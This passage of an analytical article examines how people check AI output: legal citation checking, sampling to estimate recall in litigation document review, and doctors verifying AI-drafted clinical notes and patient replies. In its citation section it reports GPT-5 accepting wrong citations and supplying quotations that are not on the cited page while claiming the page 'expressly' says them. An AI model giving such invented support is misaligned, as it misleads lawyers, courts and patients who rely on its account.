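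GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. Only 41 percent of the passages it flagged contained an error. For Claude Code, an Anthropic agent running Opus 4.8, the figure was 76 percent, but it found only 63 percent of all the errors, while GPT-5 found 84 percent. Some false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, the free database. The test included 132 correct citations that were missing from CourtListener. GPT-5 wrongly flagged a quarter of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, flagged two-thirds.

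GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, counting each search or reading as a step. The excerpts contained about 3.5 citations each, so it needed about 4.4 steps per citation. At that rate, a brief with 100 citations would take around 440 steps. GPT-5 wasted some steps by looking up the same citation more than once, which it did in about 40 percent of excerpts, often because it had found nothing and did not conclude that the case was fake. It reached the 30-step limit in nearly 30 percent of excerpts.

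The agent found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, including "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe* and volume 216 for volume 276. These errors were small, but the lawyers had not caught them before filing.

Verma gave models the text of the cited page, so access to the source was not an obstacle, and asked whether it supported the claim. The study covered about 2,000 citations from court opinions, 750 from briefs, and fourteen model configurations. The models caught 93 to 100 percent of the errors when Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, but when Verma changed only the page number, they caught 37 to 61 percent in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs.

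One of the altered citations was to a case about Donald Trump's casinos. The brief quoted a passage on page 364 about judging statements in context. Verma changed the page number to 371, which is a page about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supplied a supporting quotation that is not on that page. In about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors that GPT-5 missed, its explanation included a claim that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" stated something that was not there. A lawyer who reads the model's explanation instead of the page could easily be misled.

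A stricter prompt, which told the models to look for the quoted words and to reject pages that were merely on the same topic, helped them catch more errors but also made them flag more correct citations. The results for briefs show how much this trade-off varied between models:

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Correct citations flagged | Wrong pages caught, stricter prompt | Correct citations flagged, stricter prompt |
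| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 79.6% | 50.8% | 89.0% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 82.0% | 14.4% | 89.0% | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.0% | 5.4% | 77.3% | 7.1% |

Verma concludes that the prompt made models more likely to flag any citation, but no better at telling good citations from bad. GPT-4o's results fit that conclusion, but with the prompt Claude Opus 4.6 caught 23 percentage points more of the errors while flagging fewer than 2 points more of the correct citations.

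Suppose a brief has 60 citations, three of which give the wrong page. With the stricter prompt, GPT-5.4 would flag about 15 citations, including 2.7 of the three errors on average. Claude Opus 4.6 would flag about six, including 2.3 of the errors. A lawyer who read only the flagged pages would avoid at least three-quarters of the reading, but would miss one error in every three briefs with GPT-5.4, or two in every three with Claude Opus 4.6. Neither study tested today's leading models, which may do better.

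People also sometimes disagree about whether a page supports a claim. Three legal analysts labelled a sample of Verma's citations without knowing which ones had been altered. Their labels matched the expected answers 88 percent of the time for court opinions and 84 percent for briefs. All three agreed on nine of ten citations from opinions and eight of ten from briefs. These samples are tiny, and most of the citations had the same label, so the analysts would often have agreed by chance. For the briefs, a standard measure of agreement that corrects for chance was slightly below zero, though Verma considers it unreliable when one label is so common. Some altered pages may also have happened to support the claim, in which case the models did a little better than their scores suggest.

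### More citations, and less familiar ones

Better drafting models do not necessarily reduce the work of checking. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT released between late 2023 and late 2025, and checked the more than 8,000 resulting citations. The share that were fake or mismatched fell from around 25 percent with GPT-3.5 to 1.2 percent with the best version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6 percent with GPT-5.1. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, and less familiar ones. Other courts had cited the typical case in GPT-3.5's drafts more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for GPT-4o.

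A checker who does not know which citations are false has to look up all of them, so the work depends on the number of citations and very little on the error rate. If a model's error rate falls from 2 to 1 percent while its briefs grow from 20 citations to 40, each brief still contains 0.4 false citations on average, but the checker has twice as many citations to look up. Obscure cases take more work to check because lawyers are less likely to know them and free databases are less likely to include them.

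Liu and colleagues also predicted that the problem of fake citations would not correct itself, but newer evidence counts against that. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* described a retest of 20 models released up to late 2026, in which the newer models almost never invented academic sources. Legal citations may be different, but court records also show a decline. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reported that recorded cases worldwide fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in about the first eight weeks of the fourth. Courts and researchers may still add to the recent figures. If the decline is real, checking whether cited cases exist will turn up fewer errors, and a larger share of the remaining errors will be found only by reading the cases.

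### Why lawyers skip the lookup

In *Mata*, a passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT to oppose an airline's request to dismiss his injury claim, and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, tried to look up the invented case *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* and could not find it. CaseBriefsCo quotes his testimony that he thought the case might be unpublished or difficult to access and never imagined that ChatGPT had made it up. His firm had only a limited research subscription, so he was used to failed searches. When the court asked for copies of the decisions, the lawyers supplied text that ChatGPT had also written. Asking the producer for evidence helps only if the checker can confirm it elsewhere. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

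Many others have made the same mistake since. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It listed 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026, and Robert gave the total as 2,334 in late November. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counted more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers.

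The true number of bad filings is certainly higher than the count. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) pointed out that courts miss many fake citations, do not always mention the ones they find, and often issue decisions that researchers cannot easily see. Still, Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. Nobody can turn the count into an error rate without knowing how many filings used AI.

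The database is also a poor guide to how common each type of error is. An analysis by the company LawDistrict, described in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), found that 53 percent of 3,609 recorded errors were invented cases, 26 percent were misdescribed cases and 20 percent were false quotations. A lookup would catch about half of these errors. But judges and opponents find invented cases more easily than misdescribed ones, so misdescriptions probably make up a larger share of the errors that nobody has caught.

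Lawyers often blame lack of time. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) examined 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that 90 percent of the firms had no more than 25 lawyers, and half were solo practices. Lawyers in small firms often have heavy caseloads and little support. The figure does not show that small firms are more careless, because it does not account for their share of all court filings.

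Some lawyers spent time on checking but trusted AI too much and left the work to it, so lack of time does not explain every case. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in which a lawyer put a brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. Of the 60 cases the brief cited, 14 did not exist. At a minute or two per case, looking them all up would have taken one to two hours. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported that a Louisiana lawyer learned from a law clerk that a draft contained fabricated quotations, asked the chatbot Claude to correct them, and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more quotations that were false or misrepresented.

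### Who pays when the filer does not check

If the filer does not check the citations, the opposing lawyer or the court has to. The best-known ruling on who bears this burden is *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 decision by a California appeals court. National Law Review reported that 21 of 23 citations contained quotations or topics that did not appear in the cases, and that some of the cases did not exist. Proskauer's *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P* (2025) noted that the lawyer admitted relying on AI to support his citations. The court fined him $10,000 and said that the lawyer responsible for a filing should personally read and verify every citation in it.

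The opposing side received none of that money. Verma recounts that the opposing lawyers had not told the court about the fabrications and seemed to have learned of them only when the court demanded an explanation. Other courts have awarded money to opponents. In *Quinteros v. Harbor Distributing*, another California case, the trial court ordered the lawyers to pay $5,000 to the other side and $1,000 to the court, according to Proskauer's *Quinteros v. Harbor Distrib., LLC, 2026 WL 1693424 (Cal. Ct. App. 2026)* (2026). The judge in *Flycatcher* awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who reported the fake cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported an award of $59,500 in Illinois.

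These awards are a poor guide to the cost of checking citations, although they are the closest thing to a price for it. They can cover time spent arguing about the fakes and asking for penalties as well as time spent finding them. They also go only to opponents who find fakes, so a lawyer who spends a day checking a brief with none has to bill the client or absorb the cost.

Clients can lose much more than the fees. In *Flycatcher*, the judge entered a default judgment, so the lawyer's client lost the case without a decision on the merits. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel noted that fake cases can also deprive a client of arguments that real precedents would have supported.

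Courts also struggle to catch false citations. Bloomberg Government quoted a Texas judge who said her busy court had few resources for finding them, after a lawyer filed a brief whose only real case was one the other side had already cited. Some errors come from the courts themselves. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) described a Mississippi federal court whose order cited a non-existent decision after a law clerk used AI. In October 2026 an appeals court set aside the injunction in that case and reassigned it to another judge.

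Some jurisdictions are trying to shift the work of checking citations back to filers or make it easier. In May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the legal authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library. In Canada, the free public database CanLII covers nearly all court judgments since 2001, and one tribunal described checking whether a case exists as a simple search there. Americans without a subscription to a legal database cannot rely on such a search, because the free database they use may not have a copy of a real case.

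## Checking document review in litigation by sampling

A lawyer can look up all sixty citations in a brief, but a large document review involves too many decisions to recheck them all. In an American civil lawsuit, each side may require the other to hand over documents that bear on the dispute, which lawyers call responsive or relevant. Finding them means sorting the emails, chat messages and files of everyone involved, which can number in the millions. An article in the Journal of Technology Law & Policy's *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (2026) cites a case in which handling 322,524 documents cost $791,700, or about $2.45 each.

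Rereading every document would take about as much work as the original review, so lawyers check a random sample instead. If reviewers have read a million documents, a sample of 3,000 takes about 0.3 percent as much reading, a far lower checking ratio than the GDPval average.

Software already does much of the sorting. In technology-assisted review, people label some documents as relevant or not, a model learns from the labels and ranks the rest, and people read down the ranking until few relevant documents turn up. They discard the others unread. Newer tools use a language model that follows written instructions and needs no labelled examples.

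### Recall, precision and elusion

*Recall* is the share of all relevant documents that the review found. *Precision* is the share of the selected documents that really are relevant. *Elusion* is the share of the discarded pile that is relevant. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, give the standard formulas:

- recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*)
- precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*)
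- elusion = *FN* / (*FN* + *TN*)

Here *TP* is the number of relevant documents selected, *FP* the irrelevant ones selected, *FN* the relevant ones discarded and *TN* the irrelevant ones discarded.

Suppose 10,000 of a million documents are relevant, and a review selects 20,000 documents, including 7,500 of the relevant ones. Recall is 75 percent and precision is 37.5 percent. The discarded pile holds 980,000 documents, of which 2,500 are relevant, so elusion is about 0.26 percent. Elusion is this low even though the review missed a quarter of the relevant documents, and a review that discarded everything would still have an elusion of only 1 percent. The opposing party therefore cares mostly about recall, which must be calculated from the elusion figure.

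### From a sample to an estimate of recall

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article published by an association of specialists in electronic evidence, works through a hypothetical review of five million documents. Reviewers read a million of them and the software discarded the rest unread. An expert then rereads a random sample from each pile:

| Pile | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant in pile |
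| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Discarded unread | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

The usual shortcut is to sample only the unread pile. In this example, 40 of 2,000 sampled documents are relevant, so elusion is 2 percent and the pile holds an estimated 80,000 relevant documents. If the reviewers' labels are all correct, they found 250,000 relevant documents, and recall is 250,000 / (250,000 + 80,000), or 76 percent. Given sampling error alone, the true elusion could be from about 1.4 to 2.6 percent, which corresponds to a recall of roughly 70 to 82 percent.

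But the other two samples show that some labels are wrong. Reviewers rejected an estimated 300,000 relevant documents and accepted 25,000 irrelevant ones. The corrected recall is 225,000 / (225,000 + 300,000 + 80,000), or 37 percent.

The article's author has advised plaintiffs in several large cases, and the assumption that reviewers wrongly reject 40 percent of a pile is extreme. But real reviews have shown the same problem. ACEDS cites a 2024 comparison on 169,000 real documents in which the shortcut overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five instances.

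The law firm Redgrave found a similar gap in 2026, when it ran two reviews of 45,004 documents from the archive of the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. In one, a team of 24 people worked with software that learned from their labels. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that a sample of the discarded, unread documents contained no relevant ones, so the standard check put recall at 100 percent. An expert's reading of 1,000 documents drawn from the whole collection put it at 64 percent. Reviewers had read the missing documents and wrongly rejected them, so no sample of the unread documents could reveal them. The software had also learned from these mistakes.

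Judges have begun to reject plans to sample only the unread pile of documents. In lawsuits over sexual assaults on Uber passengers and over insulin prices, they required samples from all three piles.

### Why rare documents make the check expensive

For a proportion *p* estimated from *n* randomly chosen items, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The margin is widest when *p* is one half. At that value, a margin of 5 percentage points requires *n* = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 385 items.

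Recall is a proportion of the relevant documents only, so the sample needs 385 relevant documents, however many irrelevant ones come with them. If 1 percent of the collection is relevant, the expert has to read about 38,500 documents to find that many (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021, *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*). At $2.45 each, that would cost about $94,000. In the example with a million documents and 75 percent recall, the expert could sample only the discarded pile and trust the labels on the rest, but would still have to read about 21,000 documents to estimate recall to within 5 points.

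The required sample barely grows with the size of the collection. A sample of 38,500 documents is less than 1 percent of a collection of five million, but in a collection of 50,000 the expert would have to read more than 40 percent of the documents, even after the usual statistical correction for small populations. Sampling therefore takes far less work than a second review in the largest cases, but comes close to one in small cases where relevant documents are rare.

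In practice, lawyers use much smaller samples. Yang and colleagues describe an "odd fixation" on the number 2,399, the sample size that estimates elusion to within 2 percentage points. In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) object that vendors quote such margins as if they applied to recall. If 1 percent of documents are relevant, a random sample of 2,400 contains about 24 relevant ones. At a true recall of 75 percent, the margin of error for recall is about 17 percentage points. A sample of 385 documents would contain about four relevant ones, which makes it almost useless for estimating recall. Grossman and Cormack conclude that samples of these sizes may reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

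Redgrave's sample of 1,000 had the same weakness. The expert marked 73 documents as relevant, so the 64 percent figure has a margin of error of about 11 points. That is precise enough to rule out 100 percent recall, but not to distinguish 60 percent from 70 percent.

Lawyers can also bias the estimate by checking it repeatedly. In many reviews, they recalculate recall after each batch and stop the first time it reaches the target, so they tend to stop when the estimate is too high. Lewis and colleagues show this with a collection in which every document is relevant and the target is 50 percent. With a sample of 10 documents, the review stops at an average recall of about 45 percent, compared with 49.5 percent for a sample of 100. The problem therefore matters mainly when relevant documents are scarce.

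### The expert can be wrong too

All these calculations treat the expert's reading of the sample as correct. Grossman and Cormack report that if one expert reviewed an entire collection and a second expert graded the result, recall and precision would each be about 65 percent. Using the majority vote of three experts might raise both to about 75 percent. A measured recall of 70 percent could therefore come from a poor review, or from a good one whose reviewers judged relevance slightly differently from the grader.

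In the Redgrave study's second review, a generative AI tool called Relativity aiR sorted the same documents. Keeling reports in *Results Are In* that the tool had 88 percent recall and 29 percent precision, compared with 39 percent precision for the team. It took 18 hours of a lawyer's time, while the team spent 1,123 hours. The expert then looked again at 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant and the tool had marked relevant, this time with the tool's reasons in front of him. He changed ten to relevant and, according to Cameron, moved six more to "borderline".

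Keeling, who led the study and wrote about it on the vendor's blog, thinks the tool caught what the expert had missed. Cameron points out that the expert would then have missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12 percent, and that nobody tested whether the tool's explanations could also lead him to reverse correct decisions. Without a second expert, we can't tell whether he was correcting mistakes or trusting persuasive explanations too much. He kept most of his original decisions, which is some evidence that he wasn't simply deferring to the tool.

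Knowing where a document came from can also bias the person checking it. Grossman and Cormack compare such checkers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people who knew the answer. A reviewer who knows that every document in a sample came from the discarded pile expects to find nothing relevant, and may mark a borderline email as irrelevant when it would have been marked relevant in another sample. This makes elusion look lower and recall look higher. Mixing documents from all the piles and hiding their earlier labels removes the cue and takes little extra work.

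### Schulte v. LinkedIn and FTC v. Uber

The side that reviews the documents usually checks the review as well, and the other side may never see the results. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers to LinkedIn's paid service accuse the company of monopolising its market. LinkedIn used 25 search strings to narrow its files to 204,444 documents, then used Relativity aiR to decide which were relevant. Peck (2026), in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, calls the resulting order the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final relevance decisions. Nobody in the case had challenged that use.

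LinkedIn disclosed that it had used no training set, that the tool made the final decisions, and that people reviewed samples "taken from each responsiveness type" (quoted in Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026, *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*). Sampling both accepted and rejected documents is the right design for estimating recall, but the disclosure did not give the sample sizes or the results.

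The plaintiffs asked for elusion estimates, the document error rate and the number of people checking the tool's decisions. They also wanted LinkedIn to skip the search strings and run the tool on all the files of 19 employees. Judge Laurel Beeler refused these requests on 30 June 2026. She found that running the tool on all those files would mean processing several terabytes at great expense, and that the plaintiffs had not shown the search strings to be too narrow. She told the two sides to discuss the strings.

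Beeler gave two reasons for withholding the error figures. An earlier order in the case required the parties only to disclose that they were using technology-assisted review, and LinkedIn had done so. Courts are also reluctant to allow "discovery on discovery", meaning demands for information about how the other side searched, unless there is evidence of a specific deficiency. The plaintiffs had pointed only to the 204,444 documents, and Beeler held that this number was not enough.

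The search strings matter because losses compound from one stage to the next. Grossman and Cormack give an example in which search terms find 70 percent of relevant documents, software finds 80 percent of those, and human reviewers keep 75 percent of the relevant documents that remain. Overall recall is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42 percent. A sample taken after the search strings have run cannot show what they removed. If LinkedIn's strings found 70 percent of the relevant documents and aiR matched its 88 percent recall from the Redgrave study, overall recall would be about 62 percent, but a check of aiR alone would show 88 percent.

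ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* notes that only the producing side has the data needed to measure elusion. The plaintiffs therefore need evidence of a gap before they can see the figures most likely to reveal one. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) argues that the court was right to ask whether the process was reasonable without auditing the software. Parties can also agree in advance to exchange elusion rates and other error figures, as both sides did in *James v. Cerebras*, another recent case in the same district, described in ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026).

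Two days after Beeler signed her order, another judge in the district ruled differently. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was suing Uber, suspected that the company was handing over too little, because its reviewers were marking only about 10 percent of documents as relevant. Uber said the rate was low because its search terms were broad, while the FTC said Uber's reviewers were too strict. According to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026), Judge Thomas Hixson saw "no real way to answer that question without data". He ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of 300 documents that its reviewers had marked irrelevant when they first trained the software. He refused to raise Uber's recall target from 75 to 85 percent, because the deadline was 11 days away.

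A sample of 300 rejected documents is enough to settle a dispute like this if the disagreement is large. Of every 1,000 documents, Uber's reviewers accepted about 100 and rejected 900. If they were wrong about a tenth of the rejected documents, they missed 90 relevant ones, and recall was at most 100/190, or 53 percent. The sample would then contain about 30 relevant documents. If they were wrong about only 1 percent, recall could be as high as 92 percent, and the sample would contain about three. Like Uber's own checkers, the FTC's lawyers would know that Uber had rejected every document in the sample, but they have a motive to find mistakes, while Uber's checkers have the opposite motive.

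The facts do not fully explain why the orders differ, since the FTC's suspicion also rested largely on numbers. In *Schulte*, an existing order limited what LinkedIn had to disclose, and the plaintiffs asked for the results of its internal checks. The FTC asked for documents it could judge for itself. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) notes that courts have long been split on how much the producing side must reveal. Hixson's approach gives the better check, because the rejected documents are the most likely place to find evidence that reviewers rejected relevant ones.

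### When one document matters

A sound sample can establish what share of a pile is relevant, for example between 1.4 and 2.6 percent, but not that a particular document is absent. If the discarded pile of four million documents contains one email in which an executive admits to the scheme, a random sample of 2,000 has a 1 in 2,000 chance of including it. The expert would have to read a random 95 percent of the pile to have a 95 percent chance of finding the email.

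Recall does not show whether a review missed an important document, because it counts every relevant document equally. A review with 90 percent recall may have missed only routine meeting invitations, or it may have missed the email that would decide the case. Federal rules require a lawyer to certify that a production of documents follows a reasonable inquiry, not that it is complete, so a lawyer can properly sign even if the review missed that email.

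Sampling also works only because each document needs a yes-or-no decision. Cameron notes that lawyers use the same kind of software to write summaries and chronologies, which have no comparable answer key. A chronology can cite the right documents and still misread them, or leave out a meeting that explains the other events.

Finding a crucial missing document takes a targeted search. ACEDS suggests looking for reports and attachments that are mentioned in the produced emails but were not produced, unexplained gaps in one person's correspondence, and documents found in a third party's files but not in the defendant's. These checks don't estimate recall, but an email with the words "see attached" and no attachment points to a particular missing document, which is the kind of specific deficiency that Beeler said the plaintiffs had failed to show.

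## Checking AI-drafted medical notes and messages

A doctor who checks an AI-drafted note just after the visit can check much of it from memory. A reply to a patient's message is harder to check, because the doctor may not have thought about the patient for months and has to look at the record. A discharge summary, which tells a patient's other doctors what happened during a hospital stay, may draw on weeks of entries by dozens of staff. To check it, the doctor who signs it may have to reread all those entries, which is most of the work of writing the summary.

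### Notes of a visit

An ambient AI scribe listens to a medical visit and drafts the note, which the doctor edits and signs. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a competing scribe called Nabla, or usual practice. Over two months, doctors with Nabla reduced their time in notes by 9.5 percent relative to the control group. The reduction with DAX was 1.7 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. HealthDay reported that time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla and 18 seconds in the control group, so the scribe itself saved about 23 seconds per note.

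These averages cover all visits, but doctors used Nabla for only 29.5 percent of theirs. If it made no difference to the other visits, it saved about 78 seconds, or roughly a third of the usual time, on each note it drafted.

In a second trial, at the University of Wisconsin, 66 clinicians began using the scribe Abridge in three randomly assigned waves. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that time spent in notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day. The typical clinician used the scribe for 71 percent of notes, which may explain why the saving was larger than at UCLA. In a post republished by OncoDaily, Karandeep Singh, a health AI executive at UC San Diego, put the savings in the two trials at 7 to 22 minutes a day and warned that the software logs may overstate them.

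*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a much larger, non-randomised study that found a similar effect. The study compared changes among 8,581 clinicians, about a fifth of whom adopted scribes. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours, but their total time in the record fell by only 13.4 minutes, so they apparently spent some of the saved time on other tasks in the record.

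Time in notes includes checking drafts, correcting them and writing other notes from scratch, so these results do not give a checking ratio. Dividing the time doctors spend on notes with a scribe by the time they spend without one gives an upper limit for the ratio, provided the doctors check properly. Four studies allow this calculation. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* used simulated primary care visits, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* used about 10,000 real emergency visits, and *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives figures from two studies of clinicians using DAX and Abridge.

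| Setting | Documentation without a scribe | With a scribe | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated primary care | 36.3% of the visit | 11.2% of the visit | 0.31 |
| Emergency department | 254 seconds | 173 seconds | 0.68 |
| 332 doctors, before and after Abridge | 5.1 minutes | 4.2 minutes | 0.82 |
| 99 clinicians using DAX | 5.3 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 0.85 |

The simulation gives by far the lowest ratio, perhaps because no real patient depended on the note. The last two figures may include notes that clinicians wrote without the scribe, which would raise the ratio. The emergency figure is probably the best guide to real work, and it matches the estimate of a third saved per note at UCLA. The emergency figure is also well above GDPval's average of 0.27, though that average leaves out repairs.

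### Errors in the notes

Spending less time on notes helps only if the doctor still catches the errors. Doctors in the UCLA trial reported that both scribes made clinically significant mistakes "occasionally". *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) measured error rates at the University of California, Davis, where 31 doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. Eighteen percent of the rated drafts left out something the doctor would have included, 11.5 percent contained invented information, and 9.3 percent misused something that was said. About 5 percent had an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected, such as a wrong dose in the treatment plan. At that rate, the pilot produced about 400 such drafts in two months.

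The doctors rated most drafts within a day, typically about four hours after the visit. They worked from memory, so they could not report an omitted fact if they had forgotten it.

Across 960 AI-drafted notes, doctors left 15 percent of the notes unchanged and changed a median of 9 percent of the words, with averages for individual doctors ranging from 2 to 69 percent. These figures are a poor measure of how well doctors checked the notes. Two-thirds of the rated drafts had no reported problem, so a careful reader would often have had nothing to correct. A doctor who rewrites half a note for style can also overlook a wrong dose.

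Comparing notes with transcripts avoids relying on memory. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. An AI model, Claude Opus 5, searched the resulting 565 notes and proposed 13,678 possible errors. Claude rated 5,898 of these important enough to pursue, then it and GPT-5.5, a model from another company, tried to refute them. At least one error survived in 31 percent of the notes. The figure was 25 percent after excluding invented names, sexes and dates, some of which a linked patient record would have prevented. Omissions appeared in 15.4 percent of the notes, close to the rate at Davis.

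The total number of errors depends heavily on what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues gave the reviewing models a lenient instruction instead of a strict one, the models upheld 79 percent of suspected errors, up from 9 percent. Two doctors who reviewed samples agreed with all but one of the errors that the models had upheld. They also found that 13 important suspected errors were genuine even though the models had rejected them, which suggests that the strict count is too low.

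A doctor who remembers the consultation can easily catch some of these errors. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. The doctor who made the call knows that no examination took place, but a specialist reading the note a year later does not. Other errors are obvious to any reader. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, or "plant care". A wrong but plausible number is easier to miss. One doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave the dose as 500 mg, half the correct amount.

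### Why omissions take longer to find

Suppose a patient with a cough mentions that penicillin once caused a rash. The doctor prescribes a different antibiotic and gives the same advice about paracetamol. The scribe's draft reads:

> Productive cough for five days. Fever. Crackles at the base of the right lung. Probable chest infection. Doxycycline for five days. Paracetamol 500 mg up to four times daily. Return if breathless.

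The draft has a wrong dose and omits an allergy. A checker can find the wrong dose by comparing each of the draft's seven statements with the recording. The sixth doesn't match, so the checker knows what to fix.

Even if all seven statements matched the recording, the allergy would still be missing. To notice the omission, the checker has to list the facts from the conversation, decide which belong in the note, and look for each one. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), such lists averaged 25 to 33 important facts per consultation, depending on the source of the recordings. With 30 facts, the checker makes about four times as many comparisons as for the seven statements, after making the list. Each comparison also takes longer, because the checker has to read the whole note before concluding that a fact is absent. In notes that the researchers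 had corrected against the transcripts, about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place.

The doctor who conducted the visit can avoid this work by remembering the allergy, but a colleague checking the note cannot. A template with a heading for allergies would also help, because the checker would see the blank space under it. But no template has a heading for everything a patient might mention.

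Deciding what belongs in a note takes judgement, because doctors leave things out on purpose. Fox and colleagues compared 98 notes written by clinicians with the transcripts and found that every note differed materially. The notes were in two groups, and in the larger one the most common difference was a missing fact. Some of the differences were real mistakes, but a note that recorded everything would be too long to use. A checker therefore cannot treat every difference between transcript and note as an error.

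Language models also have trouble detecting omissions. In the same study, the researchers made 500 pairs of notes that were identical except that one had a missing, added or altered fact. They tried eight ways of asking a model to judge a note against the transcript. The model rated the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 percent of pairs with an added or altered fact, but in only 50 to 63 percent of pairs with a missing fact (ties count as half, and guessing would give 50 percent).

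The high thoroughness score in the Wisconsin trial is therefore weak evidence that the notes left little out. Afshar and Baumann reported an average of 4.57 out of 5 for 7,966 notes, but they list a language model as the judge of note quality.

### Replies to patients' messages

Many American patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and some hospitals' record systems now draft the replies. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) timed reading and replying separately at UC San Diego, where an early system based on GPT-4 wrote the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across the study's 10,679 replies, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply,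 and sent longer replies. At Stanford, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found no change in reading or writing time, although the staff reported a lower workload and less exhaustion.

Other studies have not shown a consistent time saving either, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies published between 2023 and 2025 on AI-drafted replies. In real hospitals, few clinicians used the drafts, and those who did nearly always had to edit them.

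Short replies leave little writing time to save. Staff in the Stanford study used about 20 percent of drafts. By the break-even rule from GDPval, drafts used at that rate save time only if checking one takes less than a fifth as long as writing a reply. For a reply that takes two minutes to write, that is 24 seconds, hardly enough time to open the patient's record. Some staff may have ignored drafts without reading them, in which case the drafts took less of their time than this calculation assumes.

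Better models may not remove the need to consult the record. Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI drafts with doctors' own replies in 146,000 portal conversations. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports that the drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions, and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) noted that the drafts often missed clinical context. The measured differences between the drafts and doctors' replies suggest extra editing but do not show how long it would take.

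When an AI-drafted reply leaves out a follow-up question, the doctor can notice only by thinking about what to ask, as they would without a draft. For example, when a patient asks for more ibuprofen, the doctor may need to ask about kidney disease, and has to open the record to know that.

Doctors also miss many errors in these drafts. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes in AI-drafted messages and asked doctors to review them. According to Fox and colleagues, the doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the mistakes, and did about equally well on omissions and objective errors. This seems to conflict with the idea that omissions are harder to find. One possible explanation is that many doctors read the draft without comparing it with the record, so a false but plausible statement is as hard to notice as a missing one. Finding omissions would then take extra effort only for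 the doctors who look for them.

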